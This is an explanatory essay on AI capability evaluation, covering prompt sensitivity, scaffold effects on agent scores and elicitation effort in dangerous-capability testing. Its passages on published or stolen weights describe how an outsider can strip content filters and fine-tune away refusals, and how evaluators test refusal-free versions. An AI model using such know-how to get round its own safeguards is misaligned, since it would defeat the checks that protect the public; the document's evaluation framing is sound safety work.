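Part of the dispute is about what counts as an ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of success, with one threshold for practically impossible tasks and another for tasks the model solves reliably. The second threshold is meant to exclude lucky guesses. By that standard, a model whose chance of success rises from 2% to 50% may well have gained a capability, depending on where the threshold lies, even though its pass@256 was already near 100%. Harding and Sharadin's requirement of reliability supports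 the same conclusion.

Yue and colleagues accept that random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts, but they consider 128 or 1,024 attempts realistic. As with any use of pass@k, treating that many attempts as realistic is reasonable if there is a way to identify the correct one.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that a different training method gets past the base model's limit. The method uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond that limit, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Because the guidance comes from outside the model, the result fits well with what Yue and colleagues found for distillation, and it is weak evidence that reinforcement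 learning alone would have done the same.

### A claim about a range of configurations

Weights can't run without an inference procedure, so every score in this debate belongs to weights plus a configuration. Even reading probabilities requires a tokenizer and a rule for comparing candidates. A sceptic could conclude that weights can't be an examinee and that evaluators should talk only about systems.

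A claim about weights is best understood as a claim about how they would behave across a range of configurations. Sugar in a dry jar is still soluble, because "soluble" describes what would happen in water. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) takes a related view of test items, defining capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of items that share similar conditions. One failed item is therefore not enough for a diagnosis.

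For weights, the claim needs a stated set of configurations C and a score t that counts as success. "These weights can do X" then means

max over c in C of s(w, c) ≥ t

One configuration in C that does a task well is enough to show that the weights can do it. To show that they can't, an evaluator has to show that every configuration in C falls short, and a low score with a bare prompt is only weak evidence of that.

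The set also needs limits. A scaffold that passes every question to a stronger model would give any weights almost any ability, and so would a prompt containing the answers. Harding and Sharadin exclude such prompts because a model that copies an answer from its prompt isn't trying to solve the problem. They suggest treating weights combined with an elaborate scaffold as a new model. Less clear cases, such as whether C should include a calculator, are open to disagreement, so the evaluator has to decide what to include and report that decision.

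### When weights are published or stolen

A company that controls access to its model often does not need to make any claim about the weights. Its customers can use only the configurations it offers, so it can test those. It needs to make a claim about the weights when it can no longer choose the configuration.

That happens when it publishes the weights or someone steals them. Whoever holds the file can remove the content filter, write a new prompt, attach other tools and run the model for as long as they can afford. A test of the original product with its safeguards on provides little evidence of what such a person could do. For a dangerous capability, C should therefore include whatever a capable outsider could plausibly build.

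The outsider can also fine-tune the model. Strictly speaking, that creates a new examinee, and Harding and Sharadin treat success after light fine-tuning as indirect evidence about the original weights. For a decision about publication, the distinction matters less than the result. If R is the set of weights that someone could make from w with a stated budget, including w itself, the relevant quantity is

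max over w′ in R and c in C of s(w′, c)

The developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. C will eventually include scaffolds that didn't exist during testing, so a finding that the weights lack a dangerous capability should include a date and a description of the configurations tested.

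## The prompted model as examinee

Most users type a question into a product and read the model's reply. The developer has already trained the model to follow instructions, a stage called *post-training*. The examinee that matches this use is a post-trained model that answers without tools, with a stated *system prompt* (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message), question wording, answer format, set of worked examples and sampling settings. The examinee also includes any active safeguards.

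A score for a prompted model shows only what share of a particular set of questions the model answers correctly when asked in a particular way. How well that result generalizes to other prompts depends on how much the score varies when the prompt changes but the task stays the same.

Some changes to the prompt also change the task. *EduArt* (2026), a benchmark of art history questions from educational materials, reports that models scoring above 94% on multiple choice can fall below 25% when completing a text and below 10% when finding errors in one. Recognising an answer in a list is easier than producing it, so this gap is weak evidence about the effect of formatting. The change of task is less obvious in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, which compares three prompts on a set of EU legal summaries. The most specific prompt asks for four sections modelled on the reference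 format, so a model that does better with it may simply have learned from it what the scorer rewards.

### Early evidence on formatting

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only details of prompt formatting that most readers would ignore, such as capitalization, spacing, the punctuation after a label, and whether answer options are marked with letters or Roman numerals. They kept the worked examples fixed, sampled 10 formats for each of 53 tasks, and measured the *spread*, the highest accuracy minus the lowest.

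The median spread for models from the Llama 2 and Falcon families was 7.5 percentage points, but on several tasks the spread was over 70. On one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Spreads were still large for larger models, models given more worked examples, and models with instruction training. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

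Formatting also sometimes changed which model scored higher. When one of two Llama 2 models (13 billion and 70 billion parameters) led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a second format about 14% of the time.

In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions instead. They had GPT-3.5 write paraphrases, removed the faulty ones by hand, and tested 20 models on 39 tasks with about 5,000 instructions. For 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases, they found two paraphrases under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average, while the next larger model in the same family gained 46. Paraphrases written by people produced similar inconsistencies.

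Some of these swings rest on few questions. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) reused the data in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* and report 26 to 100 examples per task for LMentry, the benchmark that includes the "excludes" instruction. With so few examples, chance alone can produce a large spread. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly whatever the prompt, and an evaluator tries 200 prompts on 100 questions each. If all the answers are independent, the best prompt will score about 64% and the worst about 36%, a spread of about 27 points between equally good prompts.

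### Answer matching as a source of apparent sensitivity

The scorer can also create differences in scores between prompts. If the scorer looks for "(B)" and the model replies "the second option", a correct answer counts as wrong. A prompt that produces the expected form will then make the model seem more capable.

Sclar and colleagues' own data contain a hint of this. They scored answers both by checking whether the reply began with the expected text and by checking whether the model gave the correct option a higher probability than the other valid options. A single small formatting change moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases with the first method and 11% with the second.

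Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation directly in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They gave seven models 12 prompt templates on each of six benchmarks. Where they could, they scored the same benchmarks in two ways. The first used conventional rules, such as text matching and comparing the probabilities of the options. The second used a language model that was given the question, the correct answer and the reply, and judged whether the two answers meant the same.

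The difference was greatest on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under the conventional rule, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small open model, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates. The standard deviation was 28 points under that rule and half a point with the language-model judge. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge, where 1 means that two templates put the models in the same order.

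On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional scorer already recognised equivalent expressions, and replacing it with the judge made almost no difference (0.96 in both cases). This suggests that any careful matching method is enough.

Rankings were still unstable on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. The human ratings also show that individual answers changed more than the averages, which can stay level if gains and losses cancel. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions and 68% of the MATH questions.

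A language-model judge has its own prompt, which the evaluator also needs to hold fixed. Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge open-ended replies from four models of similar ability, using 100 differently worded sets of instructions. The models' ranking changed under 36% of those sets. Hua and colleagues' judge had an easier task because it could compare each reply with a correct answer, and replacing it with a different judge model hardly affected their results on ARC-Challenge.

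### Newer models

The models in these studies are now old or small. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) include two frontier models released in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers, and asked for only the answer letter, which leaves less room for errors in answer matching. For each kind of change, they took the version that lowered the model's score most and averaged the drop across the benchmarks.

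| Points lost to the worst version | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

These losses are for the worst version in each group, so a typical change would cause a smaller loss. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and Romanou and colleagues regard its results as a lower bound. Even so, a single kind of change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

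Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, found that scores varied much less between prompts for eight models that reason before they answer. Ku tested them on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, using three prompts: a bare question, detailed instructions from an "expert" persona, and an order to reply with one letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%.

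Scores so close to 100% have little room to vary. The two small models are more informative because they scored around 60%, and neither differed significantly between prompts. One of them had seemed very sensitive to the prompt on a shorter test of 77 questions, where its accuracy ranged from 53% to 70%, but on the longer test the range was 1.5 points. Three tidy prompts are still a narrow sample, and Ku did not test typos. He also found that turning off the reasoning phase lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, so reasoning effort mattered more than the prompt did.

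Romanou and colleagues also separate the difficulty of questions from the effect of wording. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of Y over all questions and wordings splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

Each question has an average success rate across its wordings, and V_item is the variance of these averages between questions. V_prompt is the variance in success across a question's wordings, averaged over all questions. Two models can both score 50% with different values of V_item and V_prompt. One gets the same half of the questions right under every wording, so V_prompt is zero and all the variance lies between questions. The other gets every question right in half of its wordings, so V_item is zero.

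For some models, changes in wording accounted for up to half of the total variance. This is an upper limit on the effect of the wording itself, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, and some answers would have changed on a second run even with the same wording.

In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which wordings of a question two small models would answer correctly. They used 11,469 questions, each with nine machine-written rewordings. On the trivia questions, their best method was right about 66% of the time. Asking the models to predict their own success was less accurate, and one model predicted success for nearly every question. Some of the rewordings also changed the question. One replaced "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" with a request for the "geographical location",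 so "Khartoum" was no longer the only reasonable answer.

Evidence now suggests that clean changes of format usually move a capable model's average score by a few points or less. Much of the early evidence for very large swings came from small models and strict scorers. Typos lower scores more, and individual answers to hard questions remain unstable. A few points can still change which of two closely matched models ranks higher. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are no longer the newest models, and these results may not carry over to their successors.

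### Scoring a model over many prompts

An evaluator who wants a claim that covers more than one prompt can test the model with many prompts, but this is expensive. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, has about 14,000 questions, so 100 prompts would take 1.4 million answers per model.

Polo and colleagues' method, PromptEval, estimates the full set of scores from a small sample. Let Y_ij be 1 if the model answers question j correctly with prompt i. The score for prompt i is the average over all J questions:

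S_i = (1/J) Σ_j Y_ij

The evaluator collects answers for a small share of the prompt–question pairs, spread evenly over prompts and questions, and fits a model to them. The simplest version is the Rasch model:

P(Y_ij = 1) = σ(θ_i − b_j)

Here b_j is again the difficulty of question j, but θ_i now belongs to the prompt. The weights stay the same, and each prompted version of the model is treated like a pupil taking a school test. The fitted formula gives the probability that each missing answer would be correct. Each S_i is estimated by averaging these probabilities with the scores of the real answers, and the sorted estimates give the distribution. More elaborate versions also use features of the prompt's text, so that answers collected with one prompt improve the estimates for similar prompts. On MMLU, Polo and colleagues estimated the distribution over 100 prompts with about as many answers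 as it takes to test two prompts in full. Estimating the extremes usually took more answers than estimating the median.

They also measured how much 15 open models' MMLU scores varied across prompt templates. Within a single subject, most models had an average spread of around 10 points. When scores were averaged over all 57 subjects, the spreads were much smaller, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. One prompt may therefore be enough to support a claim about a model's general knowledge, but not a claim about its knowledge of a single subject such as law.

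Different summaries of such a distribution support different claims. The mean is the expected score for a user whose prompt is drawn at random from the pool. Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve and the 5th as what a user without that skill might get. That reading depends on which prompts are in the pool. Most test pools contain clean, machine-written templates, and real beginners may write worse prompts than any of these. Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose the pool.

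The spread between the best and worst scores is used to describe robustness, but it tends to grow with the number of prompts. Sclar and colleagues expected that going from 10 formats to 20 would increase the spread by at least 5 points for about 17% of tasks. Two spreads are comparable only if they come from the same number of prompts. A standard deviation or a gap between two percentiles is less affected by that number.

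As Mizrahi and colleagues point out, a model's score with its best prompt is useful to a developer who will build one prompt into an application. It is a poor guide to the results anyone else will get. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7B scored 74% with its best prompt but averaged 17% across all prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues' combined score multiplies the best score by one minus the gap between the best score and the mean, which gives Falcon-Instruct-7B 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32. A model that scored 50% with every prompt would get 0.50 and rank higher.

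Best values are also easy to misuse when comparing models. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six small embedding models, which turn text into numbers for uses such as search, with about 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks. By selecting the prompts, an evaluator could put any of the six in first place, including models that came last with the default prompt. The best prompt differs between models, so giving them all the same well-tuned prompt does not solve the problem. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the best template was the same across models on only about 30% of datasets. An evaluator who compares best values should therefore search equally hard for each model's best prompt.

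### Safeguards, refusals and fallback models

Developers can build safeguards into the weights, by training the model to refuse, or add them outside the weights, as filters that block certain requests and replies. A claim about a product has to cover both kinds because users encounter both. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are reportedly one model with different safeguards. If those safeguards are all outside the weights, the two are the same examinee for a claim about the weights but different examinees for a claim about what customers can do with them. With the same prompts and settings, they should score alike on questions that trigger no safeguard.

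Most benchmarks give no marks for a refusal. If r is the share of questions that the examinee refuses and a is its success rate on the rest, then

score = (1 − r) × a

Suppose a product refuses 30% of the questions in a biology test and gets 80% of the others right, for a score of 56%. Without the refusals it would have scored between 56% and 86%, depending on how it did on the questions it refused, which may well be the hardest. The 56% is the right figure for a student who wants help with revision, but only a lower limit for someone asking how much the model knows about dangerous biology. In a test of the safeguards, refusing a harmful request counts as a correct answer.

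This is why developers also test versions trained not to refuse. With r close to zero, they can measure performance on the sensitive questions instead of guessing. Evaluators who look for a model's best performance likewise treat refusals as a problem to fix. However, like any fine-tuning, the extra training creates a different examinee, and a low score could mean that the training damaged other skills. This examinee is a sensible choice for assessing the risk that someone steals the weights, since a thief could do similar training.

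Some leaderboard entries are labeled "with fallback", which means that a second model takes over when the first cannot or will not answer. Suppose that safeguards block the first model on 20 of 100 questions, and that it gets 64 of the other 80 right. If the fallback model gets 12 of the blocked questions right, the entry's score is 76. That score measures the combined performance of the two models and the rule for switching between them. It is the score that matters to a customer who will use the same arrangement, but a claim about the first model can be based only on that model's own answers. An evaluator can support claims about both the combined system and the first model by reporting how many questions went to the fallback model and how many of those it got right.

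Outsiders may not know that a second model was involved. Mizrahi and colleagues left closed models out of their main study partly because providers reportedly add hidden instructions to users' prompts or send the prompts to other models. An evaluator of such a product cannot list everything the examinee contains.

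## The scaffolded agent as examinee

When an agent repairs a faulty program, the model only outputs text, such as a command to open a file or run the code, and the scaffold carries out the command. The agent's score is better evidence about the model alone if it would change little with a different scaffold, but experiments have found very different effects from changing the scaffold.

### How a scaffold runs a model

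ReAct is one of the simplest scaffolds. Suppose the task is to repair a program that crashes. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model writes some reasoning and a call to run the program. The scaffold runs it, adds the error message to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which may then write a call to open a particular file. This cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or the budget runs out.

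*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, defines a scaffold as three procedures, h = (C, U, T). C selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model sees. U carries out the model's actions and updates the record of the task, and T decides when to stop. In simplified form, each step t looks like this:

context_t = C(state_t)
reply_t ~ π_m(· | context_t)
state_{t+1} = U(state_t, reply_t)

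Here π_m is the model's probability distribution over replies, so the weights matter only in the second line. A long task may repeat the three lines hundreds of times, and if C leaves out something important, every later reply can be worse.

METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, uses ReAct and a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, an advisor works out a strategy, then several actors propose actions in parallel, and several raters compare the proposals. Triframe carries out only the highest-rated action. The advisor, each actor and each rater is a separate model call, so a step in Triframe takes many calls, while a step in ReAct takes one.

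Programmers mostly use commercial scaffolds. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code also has a simple main loop, but the model can start *subagents*, separate runs that search the code or plan the next steps. Both scaffolds give the model long instructions, including one to keep a to-do list, and each company has optimised its scaffold for its own models.

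### Comparisons that found little difference

In February 2026, METR found no statistically significant difference in performance between two commercial scaffolds and its own general ones. It compared Claude Code with ReAct for the model Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. For each agent, it estimated the *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the agent completes half the time. To see how far chance could explain a difference, METR used *bootstrap samples*, which redraw the results at random, repeating some and omitting others. Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in only 14.5%.

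The commercial scaffolds might have needed more tokens than METR allowed. Opus 4.5's results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at the budget of 8 million tokens per task, but its preliminary time horizon barely changed when METR reran it with 32 million. METR's connections to Claude Code and Codex were also "still rough around the edges". A version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex might have done better in that scaffold, although METR doubted that it would double the time horizon.

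METR's own scaffolds were also well matched to the models. In preliminary measurements reported in a footnote, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, which are the pairings METR used. Giving both models the same scaffold would probably have favoured one of them.

Two months later, outside critics argued that METR's published chart understated the best available systems because METR had not tested Claude Code or Codex. A METR researcher replied that METR had tested both, and the critics corrected their article. The researcher agreed with their other complaint, that the confidence intervals are wide. METR's results therefore make a huge advantage for the commercial scaffolds unlikely, but METR could easily have missed a moderate one.

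Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, 2026) varied the model and the scaffold independently. They used their framework, Corral, to run three models with two scaffolds in eight scientific domains, including molecular simulation and the identification of unknown compounds. They estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability from separate sets of questions, then used those estimates, along with the scaffold and the type of task, to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the scaffold for 1.5%.

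Giving agents the first steps of an earlier successful run helped in routine work such as building a prediction model. In domains where agents had to form and test hypotheses, the earlier run helped only when they received nearly all of it.

Corral is good evidence that the choice between its two scaffolds matters little on these tasks, but the two scaffolds are similar. In one, ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests as a single text, and in the other it requests tools in a structured format. Ríos-García and colleagues treat the tools as part of the environment and keep them the same, so the 1.5% excludes any benefit from better tools. The models ranged from a 2024 version of GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and this wide range increases the model's share.

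*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared more varied scaffolds and also found small effects. It tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on long AI research and development tasks, using Claude Code, each model's native scaffold and the open-source OpenCode. The models ranked in the same order every time. No model's best score in three runs differed by more than 0.035 between scaffolds. Three-run averages varied a little more, and Kimi's rose by 0.055 when it switched from Claude Code to its native scaffold.

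### Comparisons that found a large difference

Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code on METR's tasks, but on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, it scored 55.4% with Claude Code and 45.9% with a standardised scaffold, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line, the same model scored 52.1% with one scaffold and 57.8% with another. More computation can't explain that gap, because the lower-scoring scaffold used 65 times as many input tokens, as *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

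The 0.267 swing that Zhang and colleagues found on τ-bench comes from the grid below. Each score is the average reward over the same 15 retail tasks. "Act" is ReAct without the written reasoning, and "few-shot" adds worked examples.

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
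| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o ties with Sonnet under Act and comes last under ReAct. Its drop from tool-calling to ReAct is the largest swing in the grid, although essentially the same change of scaffold made little difference in Corral. Here the scaffold accounts for more of the variance than the model does, the reverse of Corral's result, but both account for much less than the task does.

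But 0.267 is only four tasks out of 15. When Zhang and colleagues reran Sonnet with tool-calling without changing anything, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867. They found no significant difference between any model's best and worst scaffolds, and they present the numbers as estimates only. ReAct came last for all three models, which is some evidence of a real effect, but the changes in ranking could easily be chance.

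A larger experiment isolated the effect of managing the model's *context*, the text it can process at one time. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested two versions of one scaffold on 169 software repair tasks, with a context of only 20,480 tokens. One version supplied the full conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as the context filled up and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 43 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Three other models also improved with the second version, without any retuning.

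### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The most striking gap between scaffolds comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. An agent's score depends on which levels it clears and how many actions it uses compared with people. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. Both results come from ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark.

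ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scaffolds measure different things. The Standard harness gives every provider's models the same minimal interface. It supplies everything needed to solve each game but leaves the model to decide what to keep in its notes. ARC Prize treats this as the like-for-like comparison across providers and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model does with the context-management features its provider designed for it. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and use *compaction*, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue.

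The headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, 62.7% from the maximum and 99.9% from "high". ARC Prize published the full set:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. Reasoning effort makes a big difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter, so an evaluator using only one of them would misjudge how much effort matters with the other.

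Comparing scores from different scaffolds can also mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* discusses a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%. TNW had itself published the comparison without mentioning that the harnesses differed.

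ARC Prize originally objected to scaffolds for a different reason. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, excludes task-specific scaffolds from the official leaderboard because the aim is to measure a system's general intelligence, not the human ingenuity used to prepare it for the games. In a test that supports this concern, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made scaffold and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, whose features are for long conversations of any kind.

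OpenAI objects to the Standard harness on other grounds. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's models retain their reasoning both in training and in its products. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this result.

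OpenAI changed both settings together, so its result doesn't show how much each contributed. In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) varied them separately for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games. He also varied an instruction inviting the model to write down anything it wanted to remember, which is part of the Standard harness but not the Provider Adapter.

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Past reasoning kept | Mean score |
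|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (close to Standard) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summaries alone closed 86% of the gap, and they don't need any provider's special features. If this result holds more widely, ARC Prize could keep one neutral interface for everyone and remove most of the handicap by replacing the dropped turns with summaries.

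The evidence for that is still slight. Lencevicius counted one run for each scaffold and game, and chose games on which the published gap was large. Two runs of one game with the same settings scored 58 and 18. The contribution of retained reasoning is especially uncertain, because it falls from 57% to 35% of the gap if one replaced run is counted instead of the run that replaced it.

### Why the results disagree

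Part of the explanation is that some scaffolds destroy information the agent can't get back. Lencevicius tested this with artificial tasks in which the model needed a fact from much earlier in the conversation. A small OpenAI model answered correctly every time with the full history. With a shortened history, it still answered correctly every time if it could look the fact up again, but its accuracy fell to 7.5%, about chance, if it couldn't. A small Anthropic model showed the same contrast.

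This fits many of the larger results. A programming agent that forgets the contents of a file can usually open it again, so a simple loop may work nearly as well as an elaborate product. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent works out the rules itself, and may have to do so again if the scaffold discards its reasoning. Lewis's result shows that context management can also matter in programming when the context is very small.

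Another possible reason is that, as METR notes, people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, checking the agent's work as it goes, whereas METR's tests give the agent no human help. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. A scaffold that works well in conversation may therefore have no advantage in an autonomous test, and METR's result is weak evidence about how much the scaffold helps a programmer.

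Training may also fit a model to one scaffold. A model that always had access to its earlier reasoning during training may never have learned to write good notes for itself. OpenAI's account makes this plausible, but the evidence that models generally do better in their native scaffold is mixed. In *Beyond Final Scores*, GPT-5.5 gained only 0.019 on average from switching from Claude Code to its native Codex. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models on scientific tasks in both scaffolds, and neither scaffold was consistently better. Seed2.1 Pro, for example, did better with Codex in biology and chemistry but with Claude Code in physics. None of these studies trained two copies of one model with different scaffolds, which would directly test whether training fits a model to its scaffold.

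If training has this effect, a shared scaffold can suit some models better than others, just as a shared prompt can. The resulting disadvantage is part of what the test should measure if the claim is about how well a model copes with an unfamiliar interface, but it is a source of error if the claim is about what the model's customers will get.

Some reported scaffold effects are due to faults or chance. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes a scaffold that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. It also notes that most comparisons use single runs, so they can't show whether changing the scaffold moves the score more than rerunning the same agent does. Its own comparisons include repeated runs and still show real effects for particular pairs of model and scaffold. One scaffold led a simpler one by 14 points over two runs with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash,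 but no scaffold led consistently across models.

### Where the examinee ends

Evaluators who test a model with a scaffold can disagree about what the scaffold includes. Corral puts tools in the environment, while *MedicalHarness* counts the way tools reach the model as part of the scaffold. A better search tool would therefore count as an easier task in Corral but as a different agent in *MedicalHarness*. Either definition works, as long as nobody compares the two studies' scaffold effects as if they covered the same components.

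Zhang and colleagues offer a useful test of the boundary. They list the decisions that a claim is about and check whether the scaffold leaves all of them to the model:

D_claimed ⊆ D_model

If the scaffold automatically retries every failed request, as ComtradeBench's did, the score can't support a claim about how well the model recovers from errors, because the model doesn't decide whether to retry. The evaluator can let the model decide, or keep the scaffold and describe the score as that of the whole system. A claim about the model also requires that its choices be able to change the outcome.

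Tools can also undermine a comparison between a model and people. In one experiment with a scaffold called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and other programs for particular games. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Its ordinary tests exclude code execution and web search unless it states otherwise. Web search could also send private test questions onto the internet. However, a test without web search evaluates the wrong examinee if the claim is about a research assistant that will have web access in use.

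A scaffold can use subagents without adding another model. In *MedicalHarness*, extra calls for jobs such as summarising go to the same model and count towards the same budget, so the examinee is still one set of weights in one scaffold. If a stronger model wrote the summaries, the score would reflect both models, because a good summary might contain the insight that solved the task. To make a claim about the weaker model alone, an evaluator would have to replace the stronger one and test again.

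A model can also write its own scaffold. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, gave models a fixed set of starting tools, had each build a complete scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, and let it revise the code twice after playing five games. Results ranged from zero to nearly perfect, and scores improved more on those five games than on new ones. When the claim is about a model's ability to build its own scaffold, the examinee is the model with the starting tools, and the finished scaffold is part of its answer. If someone then reuses that scaffold for other tasks, it becomes part of a new examinee.

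### A person and a model together

A person who intervenes during the test can change the examinee too. Approving a command without comment adds little, but pointing out the faulty line may solve the task. An evaluator can leave people out, script what they may do, or count them as part of the system. The last option tests people and the AI together, so it suits claims about what people can achieve with AI.

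Hong and colleagues reported a case of this kind in February 2026. They ran a randomised trial in which novices carried out laboratory work related to making viruses. One group could use language models and the other had only the internet. The examinee in the first group was a novice with a model, and the comparison with the second shows what access to the models added:

effect of access = mean success with models − mean success without

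Suppose that 40% of novices succeed at a task with a model and 30% without one (invented numbers). The 40% is the success rate of a novice and the model together, and the 10-point difference is the effect of giving novices access to the model. Measuring the model's own success rate would require testing it without the novices.

The trial found no significant difference in how many people completed the whole sequence of tasks, but this doesn't show that the models lacked the relevant knowledge. A novice may ask the wrong question, fail to recognise a good answer, or carry out correct instructions badly. Perkins's studies of word processors suggest that people who have access to a tool don't necessarily use it well. The score should include those failures if the claim is about what untrained people can do with a model, but a claim about what a skilled biologist could do with the same model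 requires a different examinee.

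## How much effort the evaluator puts into elicitation

An evaluator who gets a low score from an agent can accept it or try to raise it through elicitation. At some point the evaluator stops, and the score then describes the model after that much work. *Elicitation effort* is what the evaluator spends on prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning and repairs before taking the score. If C(H) is the set of configurations that the evaluator can reach with effort H, the score is an estimate of

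max over c in C(H) of s(w, c)

With more effort, the evaluator can reach more configurations, so this maximum can rise but can't fall as H increases. If the effort includes fine-tuning, the maximum also covers the altered weights that the evaluator could produce.

Elicitation effort is separate from the inference budget, which the model uses during the test. For one agent, METR (2024) trained a *reward model*, which predicts how good a possible action is, on 8,947 human ratings. METR did this elicitation work once. During the test, the agent proposed eight actions at every step and took the one that the reward model rated highest, which used inference budget on every task.

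### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

In March 2024, METR published guidelines for elicitation in tests of dangerous capabilities. Someone who steals a model, or a determined user, may keep improving it long after the test. METR wanted to estimate what moderate further work could achieve without making the evaluator do all that work first. In its *Resources*, METR hoped that a small, experienced team could follow the guidelines within a month.

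The evaluator starts with basic elicitation, which means fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it the best scaffold available. The scaffold includes at least a command line, room to reason and a way to manage long tasks. If several versions of the model or scaffold exist, the evaluator uses the one that performs best.

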